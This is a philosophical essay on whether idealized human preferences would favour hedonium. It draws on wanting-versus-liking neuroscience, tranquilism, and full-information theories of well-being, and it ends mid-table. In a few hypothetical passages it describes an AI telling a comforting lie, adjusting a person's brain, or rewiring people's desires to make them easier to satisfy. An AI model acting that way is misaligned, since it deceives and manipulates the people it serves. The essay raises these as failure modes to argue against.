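An AI that followed idealized preferences would have to start from what people want now, and "want" is ambiguous. A smoker who sees a lighter may feel a strong urge for a cigarette that she won't much enjoy. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), the neuroscientists Berridge and Robinson distinguish two brain processes. Wanting is the motivational pull of a reward, or of a cue that signals it. Liking is the pleasure reaction to the reward when it arrives. People usually want what they like, and in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* Berridge recalls believing until the late 1980s that the two necessarily went together.

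If people wanted things only for the pleasure in them, there would be a short argument for hedonium, since a better-informed person would want pleasure in its purest and most plentiful form. Experiments on rats changed Berridge's mind about whether wanting and liking are the same.

### Measuring what a rat likes

A rat with no motivation might enjoy sugar and still not fetch it, so how much it eats or how hard it works to get more doesn't reliably show whether it likes sugar. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains how researchers avoid this problem by delivering a taste straight into the animal's mouth and watching its face. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats react in much the same way.

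Berridge and Robinson used this method on rats with almost no dopamine, the chemical messenger that many researchers then thought produced pleasure. They injected a nerve poison into the brains of 28 rats to destroy the fibres that carry dopamine, and a harmless solution into 10 others. Twelve of the poisoned rats still ate nothing 17 days after surgery, despite having food in the cage, and the researchers kept them alive by tube feeding. Eight of the twelve had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in one major reward area, the neostriatum. Three of those eight had also lost about 99% or more in a second area, the nucleus accumbens.

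The researchers ran sugar water into each rat's mouth for a minute and filmed its face from below. They played the film in slow motion and counted tongue movements and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as signs of disliking. The rats without dopamine would have starved beside a bowl of food, but they showed as many signs of liking as the healthy rats, and more for strong sugar water than for weak, which suggests they still enjoyed the taste of sugar.

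Rolls (2025) objects in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that animals make these faces even when only the brainstem controls their behaviour. The faces might then be reflexes, which wouldn't be evidence of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson had tried to rule this out. Three times, they gave eight of the poisoned rats a new sweet drink and then an injection that made them ill. Afterwards the rats gaped at the drink, as healthy rats did after the same treatment. Rats with only a brainstem don't change their reactions in this way, so the faces probably reflect a judgement made higher in the brain.

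This is a good reply to the reflex objection, but it doesn't show that the rats felt anything. Berridge and Robinson use "liking" for a process that normally produces conscious pleasure but can also occur without it. Hedonists care only about pleasure that somebody feels. An engineer who built hedonium by copying whatever makes a rat lick its lips could reproduce all the signs of liking without producing any felt pleasure.

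Adding dopamine increases wanting but, again, doesn't affect liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice whose mutation gave them 70% more dopamine than normal in the gaps between their neurons. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and were harder to distract. When the researchers put sugar in their mouths, the mutant mice showed no more signs of liking it than ordinary mice did.

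*Putting desire on a budget* gives a rival account of dopamine, in which extra dopamine changes how hard animals will work for the food they prefer, but not which food they choose when all of it is free. If so, the mutant mice may have minded the run less, without wanting the sugar more. That would be a problem for Berridge and Robinson's theory of wanting, but how hard an animal works for something would still be a poor guide to how much it enjoys it.

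### Rats that seek out a shock

The mice wanted something they liked, but Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats want something that hurt them. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to light. They placed a metal rod wrapped in live wire in the rats' chamber. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser switched those neurons on through an optical fibre in the rat's brain.

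Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to light, touched the shock rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. The other rats kept going back, even though they flinched at every shock. They took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and many of them chewed the rod. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five rats tested climbed over it. The rats also worked to hear a sound they had learned to associate with the rod.

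The laser may have numbed the pain, or the rats may have put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the laser. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and looked at both possibilities. Over three days, the stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session and the controls fewer than two. In one group, the laser acted only on neurons with a particular dopamine receptor. These rats' contacts with the rod fell to about two when the researchers turned the laser off, and returned to between 11 and 12 when it came back on. The rats had probably known all along that the rod hurt, because they avoided it so promptly without the laser.

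The laser may have been a reward in itself for some rats, since roughly 60% would work for it when there was no rod. But the rats that wouldn't work for it still took nearly as many shocks. Any rat could also have had the laser without the shocks by sitting near the rod without touching it, but none did. The rats also weren't drawn to a dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shock. The laser is therefore a poor explanation of the whole effect, though some numbing is still possible.

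Warlow and colleagues add that the rats may have wanted the rod without wanting the shocks. The rats sometimes held a paw back for a moment, as if to avoid being hurt, and then came too close. Similarly, a man who keeps going back to a woman who treats him badly wants her but not the cruelty.

### Evidence from people

People with Parkinson's disease lose much of their dopamine, and many of them become apathetic. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, cite studies in which such patients still gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. They also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button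 more.

The most famous human cases involve electrodes. In New Orleans in the 1960s and early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in patients' brains and let some of them press buttons to stimulate themselves. A young man known as B-19 pressed his more than a thousand times in a session and protested when Heath's team disconnected him. Another patient, B-7, said that his favourite button felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came. A third, B-10, most often pressed a button that wasn't especially pleasant but made him feel he could almost recall a lost memory.

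Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a later case in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). A woman with an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain found that it also gave her erotic feelings, often mixed with anxiety. At her worst, she used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

In the essay *Are Wireheads Happy?* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander questioned the common assumption that "wireheads", people or animals that press a button all day to stimulate their own reward circuits, must be in bliss. He pointed out that the electrode might be producing wanting with little or no liking. Berridge and Robinson describe this effect in rats, which ate greedily while current ran through an electrode in the hypothalamus, though their faces showed no extra pleasure in the food and, if anything, more disgust.

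Alexander's warning matters to anyone who wants to build hedonium, because an AI that measured pleasure by button-pressing might fill the galaxies with minds that crave endlessly without enjoying anything. The warning isn't an objection to hedonium itself, which contains real pleasure by definition.

The human cases are weak evidence, however. There are only a few of them, the patients were ill, and an electrode affects many kinds of neuron at once. Heath reported that B-19 was overwhelmed with euphoria, which is the opposite of wanting without liking, but we can't now check whether B-19 felt this or Heath inferred it. Heath's team was also trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, so B-19 had reasons to say what they hoped to hear. B-7, B-10 and Portenoy's patient are more suggestive because they described frustration or anxiety themselves, but all three also reported some pleasure. The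 animal experiments are much better evidence that wanting and liking can separate.

Researchers also disagree about how often wanting and liking separate outside the laboratory. Some think addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people do, and that many others take drugs simply because they enjoy them. Their theory is about a vulnerable minority whose dopamine systems become oversensitive to drugs and drug cues, so that wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. By their figures, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

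Rolls thinks that wanting and liking are normally two aspects of one system, and that "we want because we like". If someone has a 50% chance of getting a fruit juice worth 1 to them, their motivation beforehand is 0.5 and their pleasure afterwards is 1 or 0. These values differ only because the person doesn't yet know the outcome when the motivation is measured. Rolls suspects that some apparent cases of wanting without liking are habits, in which an animal keeps responding to a cue after the reward has lost its value.

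Habit doesn't explain the shock rod very well, because the rats had no habit of touching it and they climbed a barrier they had never seen. It doesn't explain addiction very well either, since an addict may have to plan how to raise money, find a new dealer and negotiate a price. But Rolls could be right about ordinary life, since someone who wants an orange usually expects to enjoy it.

### What the experiments refute

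The short argument for hedonium can now be set out more carefully:

1. Pleasure, or the expectation of it, drives everything people want.
2. If so, pleasure is the only thing people really want.
3. Idealized people would therefore want as much pleasure as possible, and nothing else.

The shock-rod experiments are strong evidence against the first premise, at least for rats, and the cocaine-button results suggest that it is false for people too. A hedonist could claim instead that pleasure drives most wanting, but then the argument would no longer show that pleasure is the only thing people want.

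The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because it rests on confusing the cause of a desire with its object. Rolls estimates that genes specify around 100 basic rewards, from sweet tastes to a pleasant touch, and says that the same genes make these things both wanted and liked. Suppose a mother first became attached to her son because holding him felt good. If she now wants him to be safe on a climbing trip, merely believing that he was safe, however pleasant, wouldn't satisfy her desire.

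A proposal on a rationalist web forum avoids the second premise by building pleasure into the definition of volition. It defines what an agent wants as the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain over its lifetime, or

*V* = ∫ (pleasure − pain) d*t*, from birth to expected death.

On this view, people sacrifice themselves for others because moral feelings bring large internal rewards, and addiction is a bug that stops people from doing what they really want. Under the proposal, drugs and brain interventions can separate motivation from pleasure, but natural selection favours creatures in which the two stay together.

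That may explain why wanting and liking usually agree, but it doesn't make them the same thing. Under this definition, nobody can want something at the expense of their own pleasure, whatever they do or say. If the mother would give up years of happiness to keep her son alive, the theory implies that she gets an internal reward large enough to make up for the loss, but there is no independent way to check that the reward exists.

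The formula counts only the agent's own pleasure during the agent's own life, so even if we accept it, it doesn't lead to a universe of hedonium.

The experiments don't refute hedonism, either. Sidgwick accepted that people want things other than pleasure but argued that, on reflection, only pleasure is worth wanting, and the behavior of rats has no bearing on that claim. The results also give opponents of hedonism a reason for caution. The rats wanted something other than pleasure, but nobody would conclude that touching an electrified rod is valuable. If it's possible to want something like that, then the fact that people want many things besides pleasure doesn't show that they would still want all of them on reflection.

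### Three ways to extrapolate a person

Suppose Daniel has been addicted to cocaine for years and no longer enjoys it. He still craves it whenever he walks down the street where he used to buy it, and he wishes he didn't. He also wants to know whether his friend Ruth stole his late mother's ring. He suspects she did and expects the truth to make him miserable.

An AI could extrapolate Daniel's preferences from what he wants, what he likes, or what he approves of on reflection. Reflective approval is a person's considered judgement that something is worth wanting. Daniel can crave something without approving of it, or approve of something he won't enjoy.

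| The AI follows Daniel's... | Cocaine | The truth about Ruth | Hedonium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wanting | Supplies it when the craving is strong | Tells him, unless a craving is stronger | Has almost nothing to go on |
| liking | Withholds it | Tells him a comforting lie | Makes it, if new minds count |
| reflective approval | Withholds it | Tells him | Depends on what he concludes |

Wanting gives unstable answers because it depends heavily on cues. Suppose Daniel's craving for cocaine has a strength of 9 on the old street and 1 at home, while his wish to know the truth about Ruth has a strength of 5 everywhere. The AI would rank cocaine first on the street and the truth first at home. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke but typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. It would be strange if their idealized preferences also changed at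 that point.

More information might not help Daniel, since he already knows he won't enjoy the cocaine and craves it anyway. Brandt's test, in which a person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, might even make things worse, because vivid images of drug use can set off cravings.

Wanting is also easy to create. In another of their experiments, Warlow and colleagues let rats choose between sugar and cocaine, and paired the laser with only one of them. By the fourth day, the rats chose the laser-paired reward 87% of the time, whichever it was, while control rats split their choices about evenly. Similarly, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, warn that an AI told to satisfy human desires might find it easier to rewire everyone to desire only to lie quietly on the ground than to satisfy the desires they already have.

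Nobody has ever encountered hedonium or a cue for it, so people's present wanting contains hardly any information about it. Someone may find the word exciting or disgusting, but that reaction is a poor basis for a decision about how to use an entire galaxy.

An AI that followed what Daniel likes would rightly withhold the cocaine, because it wouldn't please him. But it would withhold the truth about Ruth for the same reason. If he would be happier believing that a burglar took the ring, the AI should tell him that a burglar took it. It could please him even more by leaving his beliefs alone and adjusting his brain. Muehlhauser and Helm report a view among neuroscientists that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain spots in the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. An AI could therefore apply the most intense gloss possible to whichever sensation was easiest to provide.

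This procedure would lead to bliss for Daniel, and to hedonium if the AI also counted the pleasure of minds it could create. But it is hard to see how it follows his preferences. Berridge and Robinson's rats liked sugar and did nothing to get it, so liking alone isn't a preference. An AI that follows only liking assumes hedonism from the start, so we would learn nothing about Daniel if it concluded that his idealized self favours hedonium.

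### Why the wish for truth survives

A hedonist may still argue that we should treat Daniel's two desires alike. We disregard his craving for cocaine because the drug won't please him. The truth about Ruth won't please him either, so consistency seems to require disregarding his wish for it too.

But lack of pleasure isn't the only thing wrong with the craving. Daniel also wishes he didn't have it, and he would take a pill to remove it. He wouldn't take a pill to remove his wish to know what Ruth did, because he thinks people should know who their friends are. He would also feel cheated if he learned that the AI had lied to him, even though the lie had made him happier. An AI that discards the desires Daniel rejects will discard the craving and keep the wish. It would discard both only if it judged desires by whether they lead to pleasure, and the hedonist has to prove that this is the right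 test.

Evidence about the brain doesn't help the hedonist dismiss Daniel's wish for the truth. That wish may well depend on some of the same dopamine circuits as his craving, but so may his desire to feel better, which a hedonist won't want to discard.

Not every wish for truth should survive idealization. A man who checks his wife's phone forty times a day may say he only wants to know the truth, but his checking is more like a craving. The AI would have to find out whether he stands by the wish once he understands it. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss the general case in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In one of their examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't.

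Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that neuroscience might help an AI find the desires that people would endorse. The brain seems to have at least two ways of assigning value. One repeats whatever worked before. The other predicts the results of actions and plans for the results it values. Choices may look inconsistent because these systems compete. Muehlhauser and Helm hope the planning system alone contains something like a hidden, more consistent set of preferences that researchers could extract.

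Daniel's case suggests that this won't be enough. He may plan carefully to get cocaine, so the planning system can serve a desire he doesn't approve of. Rolls describes a reasoning system that comes closer to what is needed. He thinks it lets people choose goals other than the ones their genes specify, for example by deciding to have no children and devote themselves to science or music. A person who can do that can also decide against a craving, or in favour of an unwelcome truth.

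Approval is also an imperfect guide, because people are often wrong about their reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm recount an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most of the men didn't notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. One said he liked her smile, though the woman he had originally chosen looked solemn. If an AI asked Daniel why he wants to know about Ruth, his noble answer about friendship might also be invented. The AI would have to check whether he still approved of his wish after learning its real causes, which could include spite.

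Reflective approval doesn't rule out hedonium. A different Daniel might decide that his interest in the ring, like most of his interests, was vanity, and that only pleasure had ever mattered. The AI would have to respect that conclusion too. The case shows only that an idealized self can give up every craving it rejects and still want things that bring no pleasure.

### What if pleasure is a kind of desire?

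The philosopher Chris Heathwood connects liking to wanting by explaining pleasure in terms of desire. In *The Reduction of Sensory Pleasure to Desire* (2007), Heathwood argues that a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants, for its own sake, to be having that very sensation at that moment. On this view, the warmth of a bath is pleasant because the bather wants to be feeling it while feeling it. This explains how sensations as different as warmth, sweetness and a back rub can all be pleasures without sharing any one feeling.

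Daniel's unenjoyed cocaine is consistent with this analysis, because a person can want something beforehand without wanting the experience while it lasts. On the street, Daniel wants a drug he doesn't yet have. When he takes it, he doesn't want the resulting sensation for its own sake, so the sensation isn't a pleasure.

The rats without dopamine are harder for Heathwood to explain, because they still liked sugar even though they seemed to have lost all motivation to get food. He can defend his analysis by saying that they wanted the sweetness while it was on their tongues, even though they would never have crossed the cage for it. This may be true, but Berridge and Robinson did not measure this kind of wanting, and no experiment so far could distinguish a rat that wants a taste in this sense from one that merely likes it.

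If Heathwood is right, hedonium can't consist of minds with no desires. Each mind would have to want the sensation it is having, so its desire would always be fulfilled. A desire theorist would then have to admit that hedonium minds have some well-being. But this doesn't make Daniel any more likely to want hedonium. His wish is to know about Ruth, not to have a sensation, so no sensation could fulfil it. An AI that produced trillions of fulfilled desires elsewhere would still leave his unfulfilled.

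### Tranquilism

Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, draws a very different lesson from the importance of desire. In *Tranquilism* (2017), he argues that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone who has no craving for it to change. A craving here is a felt need for one's present experience to be different. On this view, pain is bad because people crave to be rid of it, and a lack of pleasure is bad only when somebody craves the pleasure.

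A woman sits on a bench watching the rain, perfectly content. A hedonist thinks she would be better off in ecstasy. A tranquilist thinks nothing is missing from her experience, so ecstasy wouldn't improve it. Craving can make this hard to see. When we imagine both states from the outside, we may start to want the ecstasy, and then her contentment seems inadequate to us, though it doesn't to her.

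By this standard, a hedonium mind would be doing as well as possible, and so would the woman on the bench. Nothing would be wrong with an empty galaxy, since nobody in it would crave anything. A person who became a tranquilist on reflection might therefore endorse hedonium passively at most. They wouldn't object to blissful minds in an unused galaxy, but would much rather the AI spent its resources on relieving people like Daniel.

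The hedonist's best reply is that some pleasures seem good even though nobody craved them. Someone who is already content may hear a choir practising and be delighted. The tranquilist has to say that this moment is no better for them than the contented one before it, and many people will find that hard to believe. Berridge and Robinson's rats are a starker case, since they apparently enjoyed sugar without craving it at all. If their enjoyment was conscious, a hedonist will say that the sugar made their lives a little better, while a tranquilist will say that it did so only if it relieved some discomfort.

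Neuroscience can't show which view is right, because people on both sides can agree about everything that happened in the rat. Gloor's tranquilism is a theory about which experiences are good for someone, so accepting it doesn't settle what a person would want on reflection. A woman with no cravings could still have goals. She could calmly want her grandchildren to live in a free country, or a distant galaxy to be full of bliss. An AI following her reflective approval would count either wish, though neither would make her present experience better.

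## Would full knowledge of what hedonium is like change the verdict?

Someone who wants a distant galaxy to be filled with hedonium is assuming that such simplified matter would feel something, and that the feeling would be as good as she imagines. Idealized people wouldn't have to guess about either. A scientist could presumably tell them whether hedonium feels anything, but they might have to experience the bliss themselves to learn what it is like.

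### Does hedonium feel anything?

Suppose an engineer writes a program that keeps increasing a counter called "My_happiness" while repeatedly printing "I have ultimate happiness!" Hardly anyone would think the program was happy. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong tried to explain why in *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015). If English speakers swapped the words "happiness" and "suffering", the printed message would describe ultimate suffering even though the program hadn't changed, so a label can't be what makes a mind happy.

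Armstrong thinks a mind's symbols get their meaning by fitting the world. When Napoleon thinks about a battle, he can make predictions and check them. If a brain just like his, with the same thoughts, formed by chance in empty space, those thoughts would correspond to nothing around it. If a mind's symbols do have meaning, an observer should be able to work out what each one stands for from how the mind uses it. Even if a programmer had labelled memory "spatula", the observer should have to conclude that "spatula" meant memory.

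This makes hedonium much harder to build. If the bliss includes enjoying a happy memory, the mind must be able to form, retrieve and use memories. It can't just contain a pointer to a definition of memory stored elsewhere, because somebody could replace the definition without changing the mind. If the bliss includes expecting things to get better, the mind must be capable of surprise. But if a mind runs the same few seconds trillions of times, its expectations will be either always right or always wrong. Even the thought "I could go exploring" is a problem if copies of the thinker fill all the space there is to explore.

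An engineer who supplied all this would end up with large, varied and active minds. Armstrong probably wouldn't object to filling the universe with those and making them as happy as possible, though he doubts that "hedonium" is the best word for them.

Armstrong's argument works well for pleasures that are about something, such as pride or hope, but it is weaker for simple ones. A mind may need a rich connection to the world before its symbols can mean "my childhood home", but it isn't obvious that it needs one to feel pleasantly warm. Someone having a nightmare is wrong about nearly everything around them and is still frightened. Armstrong could answer that the dreamer's ideas got their meaning while the dreamer was awake. But then a hedonium mind copied from a living brain might inherit its meanings too, and his requirement that each mind establish its meanings afresh looks too strict.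 He does accept that hedonium could be simpler than he expects if happiness doesn't require a sophisticated agent.

Illusionists about consciousness have more reason for optimism. They accept that a burnt finger hurts, but deny that the hurting is something private and indescribable beyond what the brain does. A nineteenth-century biologist who had learned how living things grow, repair themselves and reproduce might still have asked which of these processes produced the vital spark. Illusionists think people make the same mistake when they ask which brain process produces the feeling of pleasure.

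On the illusionist view, an engineer who copied everything relevant that a happy brain does would have made happiness, and it would make no sense to wonder whether the copy really felt it. An illusionist should therefore expect hedonium to be fairly easy to build once neuroscientists understand pleasure, and some kinds might be very simple. One advocate of trying to build it puts the chance that illusionism is true at about 60%, and wants hedonium only where making it would mean giving up little else.

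But the illusionist has to decide which of the things a happy brain does are essential to pleasure. Causing laughter presumably isn't, since many animals can't laugh and may be just as happy as people. The same question applies to everything else a happy brain does, and experiments can't fully settle it, because on the illusionist's view there is no hidden inner quality for them to detect. Two fully informed people could agree about every detail of a machine and still disagree about whether it had enough of the features of pleasure to be worth making.

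So a person who says she wants hedonium could be endorsing very different things.

| What she learns | What she would be endorsing |
| --- | --- |
| Very simple systems can feel bliss | Bliss with almost nothing else |
| Only rich, active minds can feel bliss | Something close to a very happy civilization |
| Nothing an engineer could build would feel anything | Machinery that does nobody any good |
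| There is no sharp fact about whether the system feels bliss | Her own decision about what counts as pleasure |

If she learned that only rich minds can feel bliss, many of the objections in Frankena's list would lose their force, since such minds would have memories and might have friends. That would please someone who wants both happiness and civilization, but it would hardly be an endorsement of hedonium.

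For a hedonist, the most important fact about hedonium is whether it feels anything. Suppose that a galaxy of hedonium, if it does feel, would contain ten times as much pleasure as a galaxy of happy civilization. A hedonist who wants the greatest expected pleasure should then choose hedonium whenever the chance that it feels is above 10%. At 20%, that would mean accepting an 80% chance of a galaxy without any feeling. A fully informed hedonist would already know whether hedonium feels, and so wouldn't have to take that risk.

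### Would feeling the bliss be enough?

If hedonium does feel blissful, the violin teacher who finds it repellent may be unmoved to learn this, because she never doubted it. A hedonist will say that she still doesn't know the most important thing, which is how good it feels.

Many accounts of idealized preferences would require the idealized person to know what hedonium is like. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains the requirement with a choice between two films. To choose between them properly, you would need to know what effect each would have on you, and only someone who had experienced them could know that.

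David Pearce, the philosopher who described the classical utilitarian's case for converting everything, thinks all value comes from feeling. In a 2025 collection of posts on HedWeb, he writes that any meaning derives from "hedonic tone", or how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and that nothing would matter without it. If he is right, anyone who really knew what hedonium's bliss is like would see its value, and the violin teacher is like someone who has only read about colours and can't see why people care about them. *Precis of The Feeling of Value* makes the related claim that without pleasant and unpleasant experiences, we wouldn't know what it is for something to justify our desires by itself.

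Non-hedonists can take this seriously too. Carlsmith rejects ethical hedonism but has also criticized people who sneer at hedonium, asking them to consider how such pleasure would appear if they could experience it. People who call hedonium dull are usually imagining how it would look. It might look like nothing more than a warehouse of humming machines, but those machines might be feeling greater pleasure than anyone in history has felt.

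The violin teacher could accept all this and still want concerts. She might find bliss far better than she had imagined without concluding that it is the only good thing, and no amount of it would show her that music is worthless. Even Pearce, who wants future minds to enjoy "superhuman bliss", is a negative utilitarian, according to another piece on HedWeb, meaning that he gives priority to ending suffering. Unlike classical utilitarianism, his ethics doesn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilization to create more bliss.

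*Hedonium is AI Alignment*, a post arguing that an aligned AI should convert the universe to hedonium, defines a moment's valence as its place in a ranking of moments by how much you would prefer to live them again. Hedonium could then be a universe of devices that simulate an enlightened monk at the height of bliss.

But people may want to relive a moment for reasons other than how it felt. The violin teacher might rank first the evening when a painfully shy pupil played in public, even though the teacher spent most of it sick with nerves. If her reasons count, the experience she ranks highest may not be bare pleasure. If the AI corrects the ranking so that only the feeling counts, it is applying hedonism rather than following her preferences.

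### The composer and the oyster

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that we can find out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer one, even if it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, Mill considers it the better kind.

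Roger Crisp illustrates this choice with a case he devised earlier and returns to in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003). You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like, though Haydn will still die at seventy-seven.

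If only the total of pleasure matters, a long enough life as the oyster is better than Haydn's. Suppose each of Haydn's 77 years contains 1,000 units of pleasure and each year as the oyster contains 1. The oyster's total overtakes Haydn's after 77,000 years, and the angel can offer you a million. Most people would still want to be Haydn. Some hedonists accept the oyster's life, and the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* is subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster".

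Crisp thinks a hedonist can choose Haydn's life over the oyster's. He imagines a woman who has just finished *Pride and Prejudice* and compares it with a glass of ice-cold lemonade on a hot day. The lemonade may give her more intense pleasure, but she could drink it forever without enjoying it as much as she enjoyed the novel's wit and characters. She still values only enjoyment. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, reads Mill less strictly, so that people can trade quality against quantity as they do when buying wine. On that reading, enough hedonium might make up for its lack of quality, though Saunders thinks Mill can answer the case of Haydn and the oyster.

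Critics of Mill say that if the judges prefer Haydn's pleasures because they are more pleasant, he didn't need to mention quality, and that if they prefer them because they are nobler, he gave up hedonism. This dilemma matters a great deal to Mill's theory but hardly at all to an AI that follows idealized preferences. If informed people would refuse to trade music for any amount of the oyster's contentment, the AI should count that refusal, whatever their reason.

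It is much less clear that they would refuse hedonium. The oyster's pleasure is mild by design, whereas hedonium's might be stronger than anything Haydn felt. The angel also asks only about what you want to be. Someone could insist on being Haydn and still be glad that oysters were enjoying themselves in a galaxy without composers, since the oysters would take nothing away from Haydn's life.

Mill's test also needs judges who know both experiences, and nobody alive knows what hedonium is like. Some people who do know two pleasures choose the one Mill considered lower, and he suggested that they had already lost their capacity for the higher one. A hedonist can dismiss the violin teacher's preference for music in much the same way, by saying that a human brain is incapable of the best pleasures.

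### Who could compare them?

Giving the violin teacher full information is also harder than it sounds, even when the information is all factual. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in different ways that are all accurate and vivid but produce different desires. An AI might tell her that a galaxy will hold more joy in a second than humanity has felt in its history, or it might show her a cold grey slab where there could have been orchestras. Both could be true. If it gives her both, the order may sway her, or the fact that one came as a number and the other as a picture.

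Brandt wanted people to picture the facts repeatedly, which brings a further risk: repetition can dull a reaction without showing that it was mistaken, as when a joke stops being funny by the fortieth telling. The violin teacher's disgust might fade in the same way, and so might her love of concerts. Brandt tried to limit the damage by counting a desire as irrational only if repetition would actually weaken it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that this is no real limit, because what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical.

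David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises the problem of how one person could know what very different lives are like. *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger Gwern's outline of the argument, divides the possibilities by whether the judge lives those lives.

If she doesn't live them, she has to rely on reports. Ordinary reports can be quite good, since Haydn could tell the violin teacher about court musicians and field sports, and she could allow for his vanity. Hedonium can't report anything, because it has no language or memory. An engineer could tell her that the pleasure circuits are at the top of their range, but she already assumed that. She would have to extrapolate from the best pleasures she has known, and she might be as far off as a child who imagines that being in love is like having a lot of ice cream.

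If she does live them, she could go through one after another, but her memories of earlier lives would change how she experiences later ones. A kiss would not feel like her first if she remembered a thousand others, and a concert might seem dull just after perfect bliss. Sobel therefore considers a judge who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end.

This can't work for hedonium as it stands, because a mind without memory leaves nothing to recall. Some sedatives leave patients able to respond during an operation but unable to remember it, so asking them the next day isn't a reliable way to learn whether it hurt. The AI could record the state of a hedonium mind and build a memory from it for the violin teacher, but she would remember her own idea of the bliss, mixed with her associations and fitted into her life. Or the AI could leave her enough of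 her mind during the experience to remember it herself, but then she would know what it is like to be a violin teacher in ecstasy, and hedonium contains no such person.

Connie Rosati raised a different difficulty about comparing lives, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* by contrasting it with choosing ice cream. Trying licorice instead of peach doesn't change your tastes, but a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require you to become a certain kind of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change personality so easily that there might be no stable personality left to prefer one of them.

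Hedonium may be an easier case for Rosati's adviser than another human life. The adviser has to reconcile, for example, an obtuse person's opinions about sympathetic people with the sympathetic person's own opinions. A hedonium mind has no opinion about concerts that could conflict with the violin teacher's. If its bliss resembles a simple sensation, she might be able to experience it without taking on a rival set of values, as she can with a warm bath. But the more complicated the mind has to be, the more Rosati's difficulty returns, and Armstrong expects it to be complicated.

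Several writers reply that Sobel and Rosati ask for too much precision. Stephen Campbell points out that people can compare ice-cream flavours well enough, if not perfectly. A commenter on Gwern's outline compares Alice, who spends her one day of life reading a good book, with Bob, who spends his only day being beaten up by baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which is better. Norlin suggests asking only what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

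These replies are good enough for most purposes, and they probably show that idealized preferences are coherent. They help less with hedonium, which is much further from ordinary life than Bob's day is from Alice's. A small error in comparing two flavours leaves somebody with a slightly worse dessert, but an error about hedonium could matter far more. Under Norlin's rule, if the violin teacher can't know what hedonium's bliss is like, her verdict would have to stand without that knowledge, however much Pearce thinks she is missing.

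Anton Tupa goes further and argues that a judge could assess a life perfectly from facts about it, without taking up its point of view. He doubts that knowing what something is like is a way of evaluating it. If he is right, the violin teacher loses nothing by staying out of the machine. Pearce would surely disagree, and it seems strange to say that a person who has never been in pain knows all she needs to judge whether it is bad.

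Rosati also asks why the violin teacher should care what her better-informed self wants. Someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it. Railton's adviser says what the ordinary person should want, not what the adviser wants. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a blissful adviser might recommend bliss. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. On that approach, the extrapolation would include the violin teacher's wish to be someone who cares about music, and that wish would be weighed against the bliss.

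### Learning or capture?

Suppose the violin teacher spends an hour in bliss as close to hedonium's as a person can get, and afterward wants the universe to contain nothing else. She may have learned how good the bliss is. But some people who try heroin also end up wanting little else, and neuroscience research on addiction suggests that an experience can create a strong desire without giving anyone a reason for it.

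Her judgment would be less reliable if we asked her during the hour. Sprigge (2000), who thinks our idea of goodness comes from pleasure, observes that "when life is really joyous everything seems good". Questions about the point of life fade, and we treat our present experience as though it were the whole world. This supports the hedonist, because joy seems to bring a conviction of goodness with it. But joy could also mislead her, because if everything seems good to her, hedonium will seem good whether or not it is.

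Her conversion is weaker evidence that hedonium is worth wanting by her own standards if the hour could easily convert somebody for bad reasons. Suppose we start with even odds that hedonium meets her standards, and that the hour would convert her 90% of the time if it does. The table shows what we should believe after she converts.

| Chance of converting her if hedonium isn't worth wanting | Our confidence if she converts | Our confidence if she doesn't |
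| --- | --- | --- |
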